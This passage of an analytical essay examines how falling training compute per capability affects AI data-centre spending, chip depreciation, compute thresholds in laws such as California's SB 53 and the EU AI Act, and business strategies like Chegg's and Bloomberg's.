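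The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. He had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models, and now thinks that several of them used less than a third of that.

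So the assumption that a given level of ability always takes the same amount of computing has proved wrong. Planners could have known this by 2024, when the threefold estimate was available. However, a rough calculation suggests that very little of the spending on data centres relies on it. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Ten such runs in that quarter would have used only a seventh of the money.

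### Whether demand for computing will last

Anthropic's spending also shows that needing less computing for one task need not reduce the total. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023. It now spends at a rate of about $40 billion a year, even though training each of its models takes less computing than outsiders thought.

When AI needs less computing for each task, total demand for computing grows only if the lower cost makes new kinds of work worthwhile, as cheaper computing did in the decades of Moore's law. Suppose an AI agent needs six hours of chip time to handle an insurance claim, and better software cuts this to one. An insurer with 1,000 claims a month now needs 1,000 chip-hours instead of 6,000. It will rent as much computing as before only if it finds another 5,000 hours of work for the agent, such as rechecking old claims for fraud. Some of that work becomes worthwhile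 at the lower price, but the insurer has a limited number of claims.

Agents add to the demand for computing because a company can run many at once and have them check each other's work. Research also uses a growing amount. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each word reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller size might discard it, so finding ways to use less computing can itself take a lot of computing.

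The evidence that demand for AI computing is growing is good. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months and that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. Chip sales are weaker evidence than Anthropic's computing bill, because the chip buyers are betting on future demand, while Anthropic is already using the computers it pays for.

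The payoff is much less certain. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites Bain & Co's estimate that the buildout will need $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. Anthropic's current computing bill, which is revenue for its suppliers, is a fiftieth of that. If the bill doubled every year, it would reach $640 billion by late 2030, about a third of the total. If it kept quadrupling, it would pass $2 trillion by late 2029, but hardly anyone should plan on that. The required revenue is possible at growth rates well below today's, but only if several companies keep growing very fast for four years.

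Much of the expected revenue also comes from very few customers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. AI computing use is less concentrated today. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used under half. The cloud companies are becoming more dependent on two young firms that rely partly on investors, including some of the cloud companies.

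Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared today's AI investment to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company built for years before customers caught up. That business now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* objects that the original programme cost a fraction of today's. The comparison also relies on a single success that is remembered because it worked, much like the technologies that remain on the upper end of Gartner's curve. Stanciuc notes that Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

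The vision of abundant AI could also come true, with demand growing as hoped, while the builders lose money. If too many data centres open at once, the price of computing will fall, which would help everyone who uses AI and hurt the companies with 30-year leases. Nobody can say yet whether this will happen, because most of the leases haven't begun. A good indicator would be the revenue that cloud companies earn from AI customers in which they own no stake, since that excludes the circular sales.

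### How long a chip lasts

A company that buys servers spreads their cost over the number of years it expects to use them. This yearly charge is called depreciation, and the expected lifespan strongly affects reported profit. If a company buys $400 billion of servers, the charge is $67 billion a year over six years, or $133 billion a year over three. The company spends the same cash either way, but assuming the longer life raises its reported profit by $67 billion in each of the first three years.

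Cloud companies lengthened the accounting lives of their servers just before and during the AI boom. In 2023 Alphabet went from four years to six, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the life of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its own from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. Later that year the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, said that the large companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thought a realistic life was two to three years, and was betting against some AI shares at the time.

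A chip rarely wears out before its owner wants to replace it, so its useful life depends on what it can earn. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner should keep the chip on as long as it rents for more than that, plus a little for staff and space. If the rental price starts at $2 an hour and halves every year, it reaches 12 cents in about four years, so a six-year life is too long. If the price falls by a third each year, it takes about seven years, and a six-year life is reasonable. Tracking rental prices shows which case is closer.

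Scarce electricity can shorten the useful life of AI chips, because a data centre that can't get more power may have to replace working chips with new ones that do more with the same supply. New chips are improving especially fast at running AI agents. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so the average chip in use became about 1.8 times better at running agents per operation. A company that values its old chips only by how many operations they can perform will overestimate what they can earn.

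Better algorithms have the opposite effect, at least while computing is scarce. They let an old chip do more useful work every year, and its owner pays nothing for the improvement. The six-year assumption partly depends on the demand premise, because old chips will keep earning if demand holds. If demand weakens, their owners will have to write them off early, when revenue is also disappointing.

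### Thresholds in law

The assumption that a given level of AI capability takes a fixed amount of compute does more damage in law than in data-centre plans. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that September California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of California's law after its first year, reports that the law has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, and that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover.

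A 10²⁶ threshold makes sense only if models below it are too weak to need the rules. That was not true of some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 but fell below the threshold. McCandlish said the threshold also excluded from the rules an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ as a starting point, and since June has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers.

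David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that it would burden small developers and give richer ones an advantage. Anthropic's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke on 30 November, suggest that 10²⁷ is a poor description of many leading models. His point about cost is stronger, because Anthropic can easily afford paperwork that a new rival can't. However, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. Lawmakers could meet much of Sacks's objection by adding a minimum revenue to the threshold, as SB 53 already does for its heaviest duties.

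Part of the dispute is about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to cover the few most advanced models should follow the computation that the leaders use, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to keep falling. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, training that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ today. By the same rough figures as before, that would need around 100 H100s running for about four months, down from 25,000. A threshold in operations could not keep falling at that rate for long without covering university laboratories.

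Some proposed international agreements would slow AI by monitoring large data centres. backslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for most of them, since inspectors can find 25,000 chips much more easily than 100. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶. Monitoring would work for each new ability at first, then gradually stop working, so an agreement would give some years of delay.

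A count of operations still has a large advantage because a developer knows it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. It works best as a first filter that officials revise regularly. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The European Commission can change its figure without a new law and can also designate a model that falls below it. These clauses can keep the rules useful after the number stops working, provided that officials use them.

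### Strategies that expected too little of AI

Companies have also based plans on assumptions that AI progress made obsolete. Chegg, an American company that sold homework answers to students by subscription, relied on machines being unable to answer their questions well. On 1 May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT was reducing its new sign-ups, and its shares lost almost half their value the next day. A couple of weeks earlier, Chegg had announced a study assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Although it recognised within months of ChatGPT's release that its assumption had failed, it still cut 45 per cent of its staff in October 2025, because students could get much the same help elsewhere for free.

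Other firms expected AI to be useful but thought they would have to train it themselves. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on roughly equal amounts of general text and documents from Bloomberg's own financial archive. Training took about 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.6 million at $2 an hour. The model beat the general models Bloomberg tested it against on most financial tasks, but Bloomberg did not test GPT-4, which came out the same month.

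Two months later Xianzhi Li and colleagues, some of them at the bank JPMorgan, tested GPT-4 on several of the same tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and BloombergGPT 43. BloombergGPT was still better at identifying the names of people and organisations, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57. The tests were public, so some of the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data, but that is unlikely to explain all of a 33-point gap.

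The mistaken assumption was that a model must be trained on a company's own documents to do the company's work well. A general model can look up the relevant documents when it needs them, using retrieval methods that have replaced much of the old hand-built knowledge base. Companies could have known this by mid-2023 for tasks like these. Bloomberg's decision was still reasonable because the project began before GPT-4 existed and risked little money for a company its size. Starting the same project in 2024 would have been harder to justify. Efficiency gains have since made such a model far cheaper to train, perhaps a few thousand dollars if efficiency improved sixfold a year, but no more worthwhile. Some firms still have good reasons to adapt a downloadable model, such as secrecy or the cost of running it, but that is a much smaller job than training one from scratch.

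Plans that assume AI can't do skilled work have become outdated even faster. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A company that signed a five-year outsourcing contract in 2023, priced per hour of human work, will keep paying on those terms until 2028, even for work that AI can now do.

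Company accounts have changed much less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, close to 39 per cent the year before. The survey came out three months before the latest result on the index, and the share reporting any effect wouldn't change if a company's gain grew from 1 per cent to 5. Even so, a company that expects AI to raise its profits soon is expecting a result that most companies haven't yet reported. AI's failure on nearly three-fifths of freelance projects is also a good reason to keep people checking its work.

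An ordinary company can check for both errors with little effort. It can have a current agent redo 20 jobs completed last year, then ask the managers who accepted the original results to grade both versions without knowing which are the agent's. Its 2023 strategy probably includes a claim about what AI cannot do, and the company should test that claim first.
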